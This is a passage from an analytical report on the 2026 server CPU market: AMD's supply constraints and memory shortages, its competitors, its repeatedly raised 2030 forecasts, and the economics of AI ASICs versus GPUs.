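Demand still exceeded supply at AMD in November. Su said the company was working to secure wafers, substrates, advanced packaging and memory. Eastmoney reports that AMD had obtained more supply for 2027 since its previous forecast. AMD's inventory had also risen to $11.5 billion. Inventory can rise during a shortage because it includes unfinished chips and parts bought in advance, and AMD was preparing to ship many more GPU racks as well as CPUs.

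By December, memory had become the bigger worry. At a UBS conference, AMD said it had enough memory, substrates and packaging to support its 2027 forecast, but Mark Papermaster, its technology chief, said memory was limiting the wider industry. Some suppliers expected that shortage to last through 2030, according to EconoTimes' *AMD Projects 2027 Server Revenue Doubling as Memory Could Limit Growth* (2026). Hewlett Packard Enterprise, a large server maker, was waiting more than 40 weeks for some memory components, longer than any CPU wait reported earlier in the year.

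Memory also now accounts for much more of a server's cost. Ferreira (2026), in *AI server makers hike prices up to 45%*, reports that some manufacturers raised server prices months after signing contracts, and that the memory shortage had tripled the cost of CPU servers with a lot of memory. A 17% increase in the price of the CPU is small by comparison. Because agents need servers with enough memory for many sandboxes, those servers can remain expensive and hard to get even if CPUs become plentiful.

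The slump in PC sales may free some capacity. Tan expected Intel's PC revenue to fall by 20% from the third quarter to the fourth, because expensive memory was discouraging buyers. Intel had already been moving production from PC chips to server chips, though it can do this only where both use the same manufacturing process.

### China

Su said in Taipei that China accounts for about 20% of AMD's revenue. That figure covers everything AMD sells, including PC chips, not just server CPUs. China accounts for more than 20% of Intel's revenue. Both companies therefore had good reason to keep supplying Chinese customers during the shortage. Su met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, in Beijing four days before the summit.

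US export controls restrict sales of some of AMD's most powerful AI chips to China. Ordinary server CPUs fall below the controls' computing power threshold, so AMD can generally sell them there. However, Chinese companies on the US government's Entity List, a trade blacklist, need a licence to buy American technology, including CPUs. AMD is also committing to more supply through 2029, and a change in the rules could leave it with fewer customers for chips it had ordered from TSMC long before.

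### The main suppliers

Intel's share of the server CPU market fell from more than 90% in 2019 to about 60% in 2025, while AMD's rose from around 5% to more than 20%, according to UBS figures in the Reuters report. In July 2026, AMD put its own share of server CPU revenue at 46%. The two AMD figures are hard to compare. If Intel sold three CPUs for every one AMD sold, AMD's would have to cost about two and a half times as much on average to bring in 46% of the companies' combined revenue. AMD does sell more expensive chips, but it has probably also gained customers since 2025, and UBS seems to have counted other manufacturers that AMD left out.

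| CPU | Instruction set | Cores | Maker of the silicon | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD Venice | x86 | Up to 256 | TSMC | Separate versions for cloud, hosts and agents |
| Intel Xeon 6 and 6+ | x86 | Up to 128 fast or 288 compact | Mainly Intel | General servers, hosts, dense cloud servers |
| Nvidia Vera | Arm | 88 | TSMC | Agent sandboxes, hosts for Nvidia's GPUs |
| Arm AGI CPU | Arm | 136 | TSMC | Orchestration, hosts for other companies' accelerators |
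| Amazon Graviton, Google Axion, Microsoft Cobalt | Arm | Varies | TSMC | Each owner's own cloud |

Nvidia puts its Vera CPU in its GPU racks and also sells it separately. The company expects about $20 billion in revenue from Vera and says this will make it the leading CPU supplier in 2026, according to Wccftech. If that figure includes chips inside Nvidia's GPU racks, it overstates how much business Nvidia is taking from AMD, since AMD could not have sold CPUs for those racks.

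*The agentic inflection point*, an Arm blog post (Bhattacharjee, 2026), names Meta, OpenAI and Cloudflare among the customers for Arm's AGI CPU. OpenAI has also chosen AMD's Turin as the host CPU for its first custom accelerators, and Meta uses EPYC too. Large buyers seem to be spreading orders among several suppliers, which makes sense when any one supplier might run short.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out computing time on their CPUs instead of selling the chips, usually alongside Intel and AMD machines. Having their own chips protects them from Intel's factory problems and helps them negotiate prices, but they still need wafers from TSMC.

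### Many cores or fast cores

A chip can use only so much power before it overheats, and designers have to divide that power among the cores. Running a core faster requires a higher voltage, so near its top speed, the power it uses rises roughly with the cube of its speed. With *n* cores running at speed *f*, total power is therefore roughly proportional to *n* × *f*³.

If a designer doubles the number of cores without using more power, each core has to run about 21% slower. Together the cores can still do 59% more work, provided there are enough separate jobs to keep them all busy. A company running thousands of sandboxes has enough jobs, so it benefits from a chip with many cores. But one long test run that can't use several cores would take about a quarter longer.

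The best CPU depends on the job. A slow core in a host CPU can delay several GPUs, so fast cores matter more there. In November, Su claimed that AMD led in performance per chip for cloud and agent servers, and in performance per core for business servers and host CPUs. Eibschitz Segal explains that Intel offers P-cores for fast individual tasks and smaller E-cores for servers that handle many tasks at once.

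Helion, AMD's rack for agents, takes the many-core approach furthest. Its version without GPUs can hold 144 Venice CPUs and run nearly 74,000 threads, or streams of instructions. At two threads per core, that is about 36,900 cores. Arm quotes 45,696 cores for a liquid-cooled rack of its own CPU, but core counts are a poor guide to which rack would finish more work, because Arm's cores run one thread each and the two companies' cores differ in speed.

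A CPU's cores also share its connection to memory. Vera can move up to 1.2 terabytes of data a second, or about 13.6 gigabytes per core. Arm's AGI CPU can move 800 gigabytes a second, or about 5.9 gigabytes per core. This favours Vera for jobs that constantly read large amounts of data, but makes little difference for a sandbox that opens a few small files.

### x86 and Arm

An instruction set is the list of basic commands a processor understands. Intel and AMD use x86, and hardly any other company has the right to make x86 chips. Arm licenses its instruction set widely, so Nvidia and the cloud companies can design CPUs around it.

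Programs compiled for one instruction set don't run directly on the other. Developers can usually recompile open-source software, but a company may depend on an old program whose source code it no longer has. For agents, this matters most in the sandbox, because an agent that works on a customer's existing software may need the same type of CPU as the customer's servers. The software that passes messages between the model and its tools is easier to move.

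Most of the difference in power use between two server CPUs comes from the number of cores, their speed, the memory and the manufacturing process. The instruction set has a much smaller effect. Arm chips have a reputation for using less power, partly because Arm began with phones.

The shortage gave buyers another reason to consider Arm. Yang reported in March that unreliable x86 supply was speeding up Arm's adoption. Lee and Li (2026) reported in *Arm-based servers take the lead in 4Q26 growth* that Arm-based servers were leading the market's growth by the fourth quarter. Some of those servers are probably Nvidia GPU machines with an Arm host CPU, bought mainly for the GPUs. Switching to Arm also doesn't avoid every bottleneck, because Vera and Arm's AGI CPU both rely on TSMC's 3-nanometre process. Lee and Li also report supply constraints for Vera Rubin, the Nvidia platform that combines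 Vera with its newest GPUs.

### Which is fastest?

Each supplier claims to be ahead. NVIDIA's *Solving High CPU Latency in Agentic Inference Stacks with Purpose-Built Server Platforms* (2026) credits Vera with up to 1.5 times the sandbox performance of competing x86 systems, but names neither the competing chip nor the test. In a blog post, Arm claims up to twice the performance of x86 per rack in one place and per watt in another. The two measures are equivalent only if both racks use the same amount of power. The post also repeats the 90.6% maximum from Raj and colleagues as if it applied to agents in general.

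Su said in November that Venice was significantly better than any other x86 or Arm server CPU per watt, per core and per dollar. AMD and Arm can't both be ahead per watt on the same work, so at least one company's claim must depend on the choice of test.

Eibschitz Segal suggests a stricter rule for performance claims, including Intel's. Each claim should state how many agents ran at once, how long each was allowed to take and how much capacity the system lost to waiting. She proposes measuring how many agents a rack can reliably serve within a set time and power limit. Intel sells CPUs that it thinks will do well on this measure, but the measure is close to what a buyer wants to know, and an independent laboratory could test all the rival chips the same way.

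The Brown University tests described earlier are independent, but they used an Intel desktop CPU, so they can't be used to rank these servers. Raising the clock speed produced only small gains in those tests, which suggests that a buyer with similar agents would see much less than a 1.5-fold gain from a CPU that really was 1.5 times as fast.

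## How fast is the CPU market growing, and how far can the forecasts be trusted?

AMD has to book wafers long before customers need the chips, so its demand forecasts affect how many CPUs will be available. In November 2025 AMD expected buyers to spend about $60 billion on server CPUs in 2030, but by July 2026 it had raised that forecast to about $220 billion.

### AMD's forecasts

| Date | Occasion | Yearly growth | Market in 2030 |
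|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Meeting for financial analysts | About 18% | About $60 billion |
| 5 May 2026 | First-quarter earnings call | More than 35% | More than $120 billion |
| 22 May 2026 | Taipei summit | More than 35% | About 4.5 times today's size in five years |
| 2 June 2026 | Bank of America conference | Not given | More than $120 billion |
| July 2026 | AMD's own AI event | More than 50% | About $220 billion |
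| 4 August 2026 | Second-quarter earnings call | More than 50% | About $220 billion |
| 12 October 2026 | Open Compute Project summit | About 50% | More than $200 billion |

The growth rate that Su gave in Taipei was therefore 17 days old. AMD (2026) had announced it on its first-quarter investor call, where the first analyst asked how a forecast could double so soon after AMD had made it. Su answered that the demand AMD had expected from inference and agents was arriving much faster than planned.

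Su said in October that AMD had raised its estimate three times in nine months, according to *苏姿丰将2026年称为“推理之年”，AMD预测2030年CPU市场空间翻倍至2000亿美元* ("Lisa Su calls 2026 the 'year of inference'; AMD doubles its forecast for the 2030 CPU market to $200 billion") (张, 2026). Only the May and July increases fall within the nine months before she spoke. The third is most likely the November 2025 figure, because Su told analysts in May that AMD had raised its estimate to 18% after seeing the first signs of AI demand for CPUs in 2025. The three increases span about nine months, so she was probably counting from the first to the last. Her October figure rounded July's and was not a fourth increase.

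### The arithmetic

A market that grows at the same rate every year follows a simple formula:

size after *n* years = starting size × (1 + growth rate)<sup>*n*</sup>

AMD's July slides put the market at about $26 billion in 2025. At 35% annual growth, it would reach about $117 billion by 2030. To reach $220 billion by then, it would have to grow by about 53% a year. The November forecast is consistent with the same starting point, since 18% annual growth would bring the market to just under $60 billion by 2030.

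| Year | At 18% a year | At 35% a year | At 53% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $26 billion | $26 billion | $26 billion |
| 2026 | $31 billion | $35 billion | $40 billion |
| 2027 | $36 billion | $47 billion | $61 billion |
| 2028 | $43 billion | $64 billion | $94 billion |
| 2029 | $50 billion | $86 billion | $144 billion |
| 2030 | $59 billion | $117 billion | $220 billion |

About two-thirds of the growth in the July forecast comes after 2028. The highest and lowest forecasts for 2026 are only $9 billion apart, so strong CPU sales that year could be followed by a much larger or smaller market in 2030.

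Su's October figures are a little less consistent. Growth of 50% a year from $26 billion leads to $197 billion by 2030, close to the "more than $200 billion" in her speech. But she also put the market of a year earlier at about $20 billion, which would grow to only about $152 billion by 2030 at the same rate. She may have been rounding down, or thinking of 2024.

### What the forecast counts

The CPU forecast, like Su's $1 trillion figure, estimates an addressable market, so it includes Intel's sales as well as AMD's. It excludes memory, storage and other server parts. Because it is measured in dollars, it rises when CPU prices rise, even if unit sales don't grow.

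Some CPUs are hard to value this way. Amazon's own CPUs have no market price, because Amazon only rents out time on them, and Nvidia sells many of its CPUs as parts of GPU racks. AMD doesn't explain in its published figures how it treats either case.

The July slides divide the market into general-purpose, host and agent CPUs, the same three classes that AMD uses for its products. On the May call, Su said general-purpose CPUs would grow by perhaps a low double-digit percentage a year. She said host CPUs were also growing, but from a smaller base, and that agents accounted for the largest part of the increase. By July, AMD expected agent CPUs to make up more than half the market in 2030, according to 李's *1200亿→2200亿美元！AMD重估AI时代CPU* ("From $120 billion to $220 billion: AMD revalues the CPU for the AI era").

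The forecast therefore depends heavily on the newest and least measured kind of demand. If all of the $26 billion spent in 2025 went on general-purpose CPUs, and this part of the market grew by 12% a year, it would reach $46 billion in 2030. Agents and host CPUs would have to account for the other $174 billion.

AMD says it estimates the total by adding up its customers' long-term forecasts and by analysing how much CPU work different jobs need. Both methods could count some demand more than once. If three cloud companies each hope to run the same large customer's agents, all three may include the necessary CPUs in their forecasts, although only one will win the business.

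AMD was also less sure of its forecast than the slides suggest. At the Bank of America conference on 2 June, AMD (2026) told investors that it was "still very early" in the adoption of agents and that it felt "pretty good" about a market of more than $120 billion. It raised that forecast by $100 billion about seven weeks later.

### CPUs beside accelerators

In the same slides, AMD forecasts that spending on AI accelerators will rise from about $200 billion in 2025 to about $1.4 trillion in 2030. By October Su put the 2030 figure at nearly $1.5 trillion. If spending grows steadily as forecast in July, accelerators and CPUs together will pass $1 trillion in 2029. That is consistent with Su's claim in Taipei that the data centre part of the AI market could pass $1 trillion within three to four years.

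In this forecast, the CPU share of combined spending on CPUs and accelerators rises only from about 11.5% in 2025 to about 13.6% in 2030. AMD expects CPU sales to grow more than eightfold mainly because it expects sales of every kind of AI chip to grow rapidly.

The CPU forecast therefore depends much more on the GPU boom than Su's talk of a CPU comeback implies. If spending on accelerators only doubled by 2030, to $400 billion, and CPUs still took 13.6% of the combined total, the CPU market would be about $63 billion, close to AMD's November 2025 forecast.

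### Nvidia's $200 billion

Nvidia has also valued the CPU market at $200 billion. This is weak support for AMD's similar figure, because Nvidia sells a CPU for agents and also benefits from the claim that agents are raising demand. AMD said at the June conference that it didn't know how other companies defined their markets.

The two companies probably count different things. AMD's July forecast implies that the entire market is worth only about $40 billion in 2026. The $20 billion that Nvidia expects from Vera would be half of that, leaving AMD and Intel to share the rest. That is hard to reconcile with AMD's own sales. The figures are more consistent if Nvidia includes the CPUs inside its GPU racks and AMD leaves some of them out.

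李 summarises a note on the July forecast from Barclays, an investment bank. Barclays calls the increase aggressive and accepts AMD's explanation that agents are turning the CPU into a core part of AI systems. But the $220 billion in the note is AMD's own number, so banks and newspapers that repeat it aren't providing a second estimate.

Mercury Research's shipment counts are a more independent check, because the firm doesn't make chips. If shipments kept growing by 20% a year, as x86 server CPU shipments did in the third quarter of 2026, they would be about 2.5 times as high in 2030 as in 2025. The average price would then have to rise about 3.4-fold for spending to reach $220 billion.

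That comparison is somewhat unfair to AMD, because the shortage held back shipments in 2026 and Mercury's figure excludes Arm chips, which are growing faster. Still, unless prices rise a lot, the number of chips sold would have to grow much faster than in 2026.

### AMD's results in 2026

AMD publishes revenue for its data centre business, which includes GPUs, but usually gives only a growth rate for server CPUs. S&P Global (2026) puts AMD's server revenue at $3.9 billion in the second quarter, up 73.1% from a year earlier. The other two amounts in the CPU revenue column below are estimates.

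| Quarter of 2026 | Data centre revenue | Growth on a year earlier | Server CPU revenue | Growth on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $5.8 billion | 57% | About $3 billion | More than 50% |
| Second | $6.7 billion | 107% | $3.9 billion | 73% |
| Third | $8.5 billion | 97% | At least $4.5 billion | More than 100% |

The first-quarter estimate is worked back from the second-quarter figure of $3.9 billion. On the May call, a UBS analyst calculated that AMD's outlook implied server sales would rise 25% to 30% from the first quarter to the second. Dividing $3.9 billion by 1.25 or 1.30 gives $3.0 billion to $3.1 billion.

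S&P Global's growth rate implies that AMD sold about $2.25 billion of server CPUs in the second quarter of 2025. Sales set a record in every quarter after that, so they must have been higher in the third quarter of 2025. Kovar reported that third-quarter server sales more than doubled from that level, which puts them above $4.5 billion.

AMD beat its outlook both times it gave one. It expected server growth of more than 70% in the second quarter and achieved 73%. In the *Q2 2026 Advanced Micro Devices Inc Earnings Call* (2026), Su predicted growth of more than 80% for the second half of the year, and third-quarter growth was above 100%. These predictions were easier to make than one for 2030 because AMD already had the orders and knew roughly how many chips its suppliers could deliver.

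### The rest of the market

If AMD's 46% share of server CPU revenue held in the second quarter, the whole market would have been worth about $8.5 billion that quarter, or $34 billion a year at that rate. Other companies would have sold about $4.6 billion of that, most of it presumably Intel's.

That rate is above the $31 billion that AMD's November forecast implies for 2026 and close to the $35 billion that its May forecast implies. The November forecast was too low, at least for the first year. One quarter isn't enough to tell which of the later forecasts is better. The total would also be higher if AMD's 46% leaves out Arm chips.

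AMD was growing faster than the market because it was also taking customers from Intel. Su said in August that AMD had gained revenue share in x86 servers over the year. Intel's sales are a poor guide to demand because production problems limited them. Some of AMD's growth may come from buyers who would have preferred an Intel chip but could not get one soon enough.

Most of AMD's server CPUs also went into machines without AMD GPUs. S&P Global's average price of $1,547 implies that AMD shipped about 2.5 million server CPUs in the second quarter, compared with 159,000 data centre GPUs, or about 16 CPUs for every GPU. The machines without AMD GPUs were ordinary servers, agent servers and machines with other companies' accelerators, and AMD's results don't separate these uses.

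### More chips or more expensive chips?

If units grow by a fraction *u* and the average price by a fraction *p*, revenue grows according to

(1 + *u*) × (1 + *p*) = 1 + revenue growth.

In the first quarter, AMD's unit sales and average price both rose, but Su said the growth was "much more unit-driven". AMD was shipping many older Genoa chips as well as its newest ones. It had also passed some of its higher costs on to customers. Su expected most of the growth for the rest of the year to come from unit sales too.

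The second quarter allows a tighter estimate. CRN's *AMD Q2 Earnings* reports double-digit growth in both units and average price, with units growing more. Revenue grew by 73%, so a price rise of at least 10% means units grew by at most 57%. Since units grew more than the price did, they grew by at least 32%. AMD therefore shipped about 32% to 57% more server CPUs than a year earlier, and the average price rose by between 10% and 32%.

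StatementDog's *超微半導體 (AMD) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a call transcript with a summary of the analysts' questions, confirms that unit sales and prices rose for cloud and business customers, and that AMD expects both to keep rising.

As customers move to larger chips, the average price rises even if AMD never raises a list price. The largest Turin CPU has 192 cores and a list price of $11,988, according to the notes to AMD's July slides. The largest Venice has 256 cores and costs $14,904. The price per chip rose by 24%, but the price per core fell from about $62 to $58.

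To reach $220 billion, the market would need many more chips as well as larger ones. The price of AMD's largest CPU rose 24% in the two years between Turin and Venice. If the average CPU price rose at that pace until 2030, it would be about 1.7 times as high as in 2025. To reach the forecast total, buyers would then have to buy almost five times as many CPUs as in 2025, so unit sales would have to grow about 37% a year. AMD's shipments seem to have grown about that fast in the second quarter, but shipments across the x86 industry did not.

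### The outlook for 2027

In August Su predicted that AMD's server revenue would grow by more than 70% in 2027. If AMD's fourth-quarter sales at least match the third quarter's, it will sell about $16 billion of server CPUs in 2026, and the growth Su predicts would raise that to at least $27 billion in 2027. SentiSense's *AMD lifts its 2030 AI market estimate to $2 trillion* (2026) summarises similar figures from a September conference, with data centre revenue of about $70 billion in 2027, including a little over $40 billion from GPUs.

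AMD raised its expectations again with its third-quarter results. 凤凰网科技's *AMD第三季度营收133.8亿美元同比增45%，数据中心营收增97%* (2026) ("AMD's third-quarter revenue up 45% to $13.38 billion, data centre revenue up 97%") reports that AMD forecasts total revenue of about $17 billion for the fourth quarter. That would bring the year's total to about $52 billion. Su expects revenue to grow by more than 80% in 2027, with data centres providing about 80% of the total, according to 박 (2026), in *AMD, 데이터센터 매출 97%↑…리사 수 "내년 매출 80% 이상 성장* ("AMD's data centre sales up 97%; Lisa Su: 'revenue to grow more than 80% next year'"). Data centre revenue would then be about $75 billion in 2027.

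The growth AMD needs would be harder to achieve after 2027. In November 2025, AMD set a goal of taking more than half of all server CPU revenue, and half of a $220 billion market is $110 billion. To get there from $27 billion, AMD would have to grow by about 60% a year for three more years, starting from sales much larger than today's.

### The case for doubt

AMD has an interest in forecasting a large market, but it also has a reason not to exaggerate. It has to commit to wafers and packaging based on its own expectations, and if demand falls short, it will be left with chips it can't sell.

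The size of the revisions is a better reason for caution than AMD's motives. Its estimate for 2030 rose by a factor of 3.7. AMD's results since then suggest it was right to abandon the first number, but a method that produced $60 billion in November and $220 billion in July can't be very precise. The July estimate could be too high by a similar factor.

Double ordering is another risk. Buyers facing long waits may order early and also place the same order with two suppliers. AMD then includes their inflated plans in its forecast.

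The best evidence against widespread double ordering is AMD's sell-through, the number of chips that server makers and distributors pass on to final customers. Sell-through to businesses set a record in each of the first three quarters of 2026. If distributors had been filling their warehouses, AMD's sales to them would have risen much faster than their own sales. However, sell-through is weak evidence about the largest cloud companies, which can store CPUs or install them before having enough work for them.

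Su often replies to such doubts by saying that AMD knows exactly where its chips are going. In May she said it had "visibility down to which data centers" would receive its GPUs. A GPU rack needs a building with enough power and cooling, so AMD can check whether the building exists, but an ordinary CPU server fits into almost any data centre, which makes a CPU surplus harder to detect.

Morgan (2026), in *The Money AMD Is Chasing With Its Rackscale AI System Roadmaps*, raises the possibility that the industry will build capacity and not find customers for it. He notes that prices for CPUs, GPUs, memory and networking chips were all rising because demand exceeded supply. If supply catches up, prices could fall, and the market would then shrink in dollar terms even if companies bought the same number of chips.

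AMD's main evidence for continued demand is the growth in tokens. Its July slides show monthly use rising 158-fold in two years, and Morgan cites an estimate by the research group Exponential View of 35 quadrillion tokens in February 2026. People and agents use models far more than before, but token growth is a poor guide to spending on chips. Token use grew about 12.6-fold a year, while even in AMD's highest forecast, CPU spending grows about 1.5-fold a year. The cost of processing a token has been falling almost as fast as use has grown, and small changes in either rate would make a large difference to spending by 2030.

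### Customers with a stake in AMD

Some of AMD's largest customers have financial ties to it. In October 2025, AMD gave OpenAI a warrant to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each. OpenAI earns this right in stages as it installs up to 6 gigawatts of AMD's GPUs and as AMD's share price reaches certain targets. AMD had about 1.66 billion shares in mid-2026, so the full warrant equals nearly a tenth of the company.

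The warrant works like a discount that AMD's shareholders pay for. Without it, OpenAI might have bought fewer AMD chips or none, so AMD's sales to OpenAI are weaker evidence of demand than sales to a customer that pays full price and gets only chips.

AMD has also reportedly invested $5 billion in Anthropic, which has agreed to install up to 2 gigawatts of AMD's GPUs. In her prepared remarks on the August call, Su described the purchase and a joint engineering project, but not an investment. The reported amount is almost twice the record $2.6 billion in free cash flow that AMD generated in the first quarter. When a supplier invests in a customer, the customer can spend some of that money on the supplier's products, which raises the supplier's revenue without any new money from outside.

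In these deals, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic have committed to a total of 14 gigawatts, according to *AMD Advancing AI 2026* (Burke, 2026). But the deals are mainly for GPUs, and AMD had barely begun to deliver the Helios racks when its CPU sales doubled. Sales to ordinary businesses also doubled, with dozens of first-time customers in industries such as banking and retail. AMD's investments therefore can't explain much of the growth in CPU sales in 2026. They matter more for the forecast, because host CPUs will sell only if customers can afford the GPUs that go with them.

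That question became more pressing when AI shares fell in November and December 2026. AMD's results did not cause the fall, since its shares rose by about 8% in after-hours trading when it published them on 3 November. Share prices don't measure CPU demand, and investors can be too optimistic or too pessimistic about a technology. But AI companies pay for data centres partly by selling shares and borrowing, so if their shares stay cheap, they will have less money for chips, however many their agents need. A lower AMD share price would also reduce the value of OpenAI's warrant and make the warrant's last targets harder to reach.

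On the November call, an analyst asked Su whether customers would have the financing and land for the roughly 3 gigawatts of AMD systems planned for 2027. In the answer Kovar quotes, she said AMD had good visibility into land, power and data centre space, but she did not mention financing.

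## What part do ASICs play, and does AMD make them?

OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic have agreed to install AMD's GPUs, but all three also use or are developing ASICs that AMD doesn't sell. These accelerators do AI arithmetic and little else. Su said in Taipei that the growing market needs ASICs and that AMD has every component it needs. In May 2026, AMD sold CPUs and GPUs but had no ASIC for running large AI models.

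### How an AI ASIC saves energy

Google's tensor processing unit (TPU) is the best-known example. The first version, which Google began using in 2015, is built around a grid of 256 rows and 256 columns of small arithmetic units, or 65,536 in all. The grid multiplies inputs by a model's stored numbers in three steps:

1. The chip loads one of the model's numbers into each unit, where it stays for many calculations.
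2. Inputs enter at the left edge and move one unit to the right with each tick of the clock.
3. Each unit multiplies the passing input by its stored number, adds the result to a total from the unit above and passes the new total down. Finished totals come out at the bottom.

An input that the chip reads once is therefore used in 256 multiplications as it crosses the grid. This saves a lot of energy, because fetching a number from memory outside the chip can use hundreds of times as much energy as multiplying it. The fixed pattern also requires few decisions, so control circuits took up only about 2% of the first TPU's area.

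Nvidia and AMD have since added matrix units to their GPUs, which has narrowed the gap. In Cutress's *An Interview with AMD CTO Mark Papermaster*, Papermaster cites a 40% performance gain from custom design on a given workload, but doesn't say how it was measured. He mentions the figure while arguing that most work will stay on general-purpose chips.

### What is lost when models change

The first TPU could run models but not train them. Its units worked with 8-bit whole numbers, which are too coarse for the tiny adjustments that training makes. Google had to design a new chip for training, and later TPUs do both.

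A fixed grid also wastes capacity when the work doesn't fit it. If a calculation needs only 100 of the 256 columns, 61% of the units do nothing useful.

Google was partly lucky that its TPUs remained useful, because it designed the first one before researchers invented the transformer, the type of model behind today's chatbots. Like earlier models, transformers spend most of their time multiplying large tables of numbers, which TPUs are built to do. A future type of model that relied on some other operation might run badly on a TPU, but programmers could probably adapt a GPU to it with new software.

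GPUs also improve while engineers are designing the ASIC. If GPUs do 20% more work per dollar each year, they do 44% more after two years. A custom chip that took two years to develop and did 40% more work per dollar than the GPUs on sale at the start would then have no advantage over the newer GPUs.

### When an ASIC pays for itself

An ASIC is worth designing if

design cost < saving per chip × number of chips.

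The saving is the difference between what one ASIC costs over its life and what the same amount of work would cost on GPUs. Suppose a GPU costs $30,000, and an ASIC costs $19,000 but does only 80% as much work. The same work on GPUs would cost $24,000, so each ASIC saves $5,000. If the design costs $500 million, the company needs 100,000 chips to break even. These prices are assumptions for illustration, and so are the design costs in this table:

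| Saving per chip | Chips needed if the design costs $500 million | Chips needed if it costs $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $840 | About 595,000 | About 1.2 million |
| $2,500 | 200,000 | 400,000 |
| $5,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| $10,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |

The first row shows how much an ASIC might save on electricity alone. An ASIC that uses 300 watts less than the GPUs it replaces, and runs constantly for four years, saves about 10,500 kilowatt-hours. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, that is about $840. The saving is worth more where a data centre can't get enough electricity, because the operator can use the spare power to run more chips.

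For most buyers, the larger saving probably comes from not paying a GPU company's profit. AMD (2026) reported a gross margin of 54% for the second quarter, so its products cost 46 cents to make for every dollar of sales. A company that designs its own accelerator keeps part of that margin but usually has to pay a design partner.

By the same rule, if a change in models forces the company in the $500 million example to stop after 60,000 chips, it will have saved $300 million but lost $200 million overall.

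### Who designs them and who buys them

Only a few companies use enough accelerators to justify that risk, and most of them design chips for their own data centres.

| Company | ASIC | Main users |
|---|---|---|
| Google | TPU | Google and its cloud customers, including Anthropic |
| Amazon | Trainium | Amazon and its cloud customers, including Anthropic |
| Microsoft | Maia | Microsoft |
| Meta | MTIA | Meta |
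| OpenAI | Its first custom accelerator | OpenAI |

Broadcom, an American chip company, helps Google, Meta and OpenAI turn their designs into chips that a factory can make. Amazon has its own chip division, Annapurna Labs, and also uses outside partners.

Companies rarely publish how many ASICs they install, but their agreements indicate the scale. In October 2025 Anthropic agreed to use up to a million TPUs. Assuming a saving of $5,000 each, a million TPUs for that one customer would save $5 billion, ten times a $500 million design cost. Also in October 2025, OpenAI and Broadcom announced plans for 10 gigawatts of OpenAI's accelerators, compared with up to 6 gigawatts of GPUs in OpenAI's agreement with AMD.

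### ASICs' share of spending

AMD expects ASICs to take a minority of the accelerator market. In June 2025, at an event transcribed by AMD (2025), Su said GPUs would be "the vast majority" of that market. That December she put ASICs' share at 20% to 25%, according to AMD's transcript of *UBS's 2025 Global Technology and AI Conference* (2025). She expected GPUs to keep a "significant majority" for about the next five years because developers want the freedom to try new algorithms.

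A week later, two AMD executives used the same percentages at the *Barclays Annual Global Technology Conference* (2025), but they didn't make clear what the percentages measured. Jean Hu, the finance chief, applied them to AMD's $1 trillion data centre market, which also includes CPUs and networking. Matt Ramsay gave the other 75% to 80% to GPUs. That would leave nothing for CPUs, so the figures make sense only as shares of spending on accelerators.

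AMD forecast in July 2026 that this spending would reach about $1.4 trillion in 2030, so ASICs would account for $280 billion to $350 billion. That is more than the $220 billion AMD expects buyers to spend on CPUs.

Steady growth towards the 2030 forecast would bring accelerator spending to about $295 billion in 2026. If 20% to 25% of that already went to ASICs, spending on them would be $59 billion to $74 billion. This estimate is rough because it applies a long-term forecast to a single year, and AMD has an interest in a high share for GPUs.

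If ASICs are cheaper than GPUs for the same work, their share of spending also understates their share of the work. For example, if the work costs half as much on an ASIC as on a GPU, ASICs with 25% of the spending would do 40% of the work.

### Why inference favours ASICs

AMD's July slides show inference's share rising from 40% to 60%, overtaking training. This helps ASICs in several ways. A company may use one finished model for billions of requests, so it needs many chips that do the same job, and each small saving recurs with every answer. The model's numbers no longer change, and the chip can often store them less precisely than training requires. Customers who use the model online also don't have to rewrite their software for the new chip.

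In training, by contrast, researchers keep trying new methods, and a chip that runs the current method efficiently may not suit the next one.

Inference isn't completely predictable either. Prefill needs fast arithmetic and decoding needs fast memory, so a designer could build a separate chip for each stage, but would have to guess how many of each chip to make. At the Barclays conference, Ramsay said the balance between the two stages wasn't yet stable enough for AMD to commit to dedicated hardware. AMD instead divided the stages in software and used GPUs for both.

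Agents can shift that balance quickly. A long prompt that is already in the KV cache needs little prefill, so a company that bought prefill chips to process ordinary documents might have too many if its customers switched to coding agents.

### Did AMD have "all of these components"?

Su was more careful about ASICs in December 2025 than in Taipei. At the UBS conference, she said AMD had CPUs, GPUs and programmable chips, and "the possibility of doing ASICs". When the interviewer asked whether AMD would build an ASIC for a customer, she described its semi-custom business and added, "I don't call that an ASIC business." She said an ASIC supplier builds whatever chip a customer requests, whereas AMD wants to combine its own technology with the customer's.

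AMD's semi-custom sales come mainly from chips for Microsoft's and Sony's game consoles, according to CRN's *AMD Notes ‘Sharp’ Sales Jump For CPUs And Instinct GPUs*. These sales are part of AMD's gaming business, for which AMD reported 2025 revenue of $3.9 billion, about 11% of the company's total. A console chip is made to order for one customer, but it contains a CPU and a GPU and runs games.

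AMD's programmable chips come from Xilinx, which it bought in 2022. The main type is the field-programmable gate array (FPGA), whose circuits a customer can rearrange after it is made. An FPGA is usually slower and less efficient than an ASIC for the same job, but it costs far less to change. Engineers often use FPGAs to test a design before paying to manufacture it as an ASIC. AMD sells FPGAs on accelerator cards for data centres, and also for use in robots and industrial machines. They are useful alongside ASICs but a poor substitute for them in a data centre that needs 100,000 identical accelerators.

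The closest thing to an AI ASIC in AMD's plans at the time was a custom GPU for Meta. AMD (2026) announced in February that the first gigawatt of its deal with Meta would use a version of the MI450 optimised for Meta's workloads. It is still a GPU, so Meta can keep changing its models.

AMD can customise a GPU this way partly because it builds large processors from chiplets. Ramsay gave the example of the MI430, in which AMD replaced the main computing chiplet with one better suited to scientific work and kept much of the rest. This appeals to buyers because they need fewer processors to break even. If a new chiplet costs $100 million, instead of the $500 million assumed for a whole chip, and still saves $5,000 per processor, the customer breaks even at 20,000 processors. In practice the saving would probably be smaller, because the customer still pays AMD's margin.

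Su's remark in Taipei is therefore fair if "components" means the technology and engineers needed to build an ASIC, but it was an exaggeration as a description of AMD's products in May 2026.

### Cerebras and Taalas

AMD (2026) announced on 23 July that it would combine its Helios racks with chips from Cerebras, an American company that makes each processor from almost an entire silicon wafer. Helios handles work that needs a lot of arithmetic, and the Cerebras chips supply the memory speed for very fast answers.

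| | AMD MI455X | Cerebras chip |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 432 gigabytes | 44 gigabytes |
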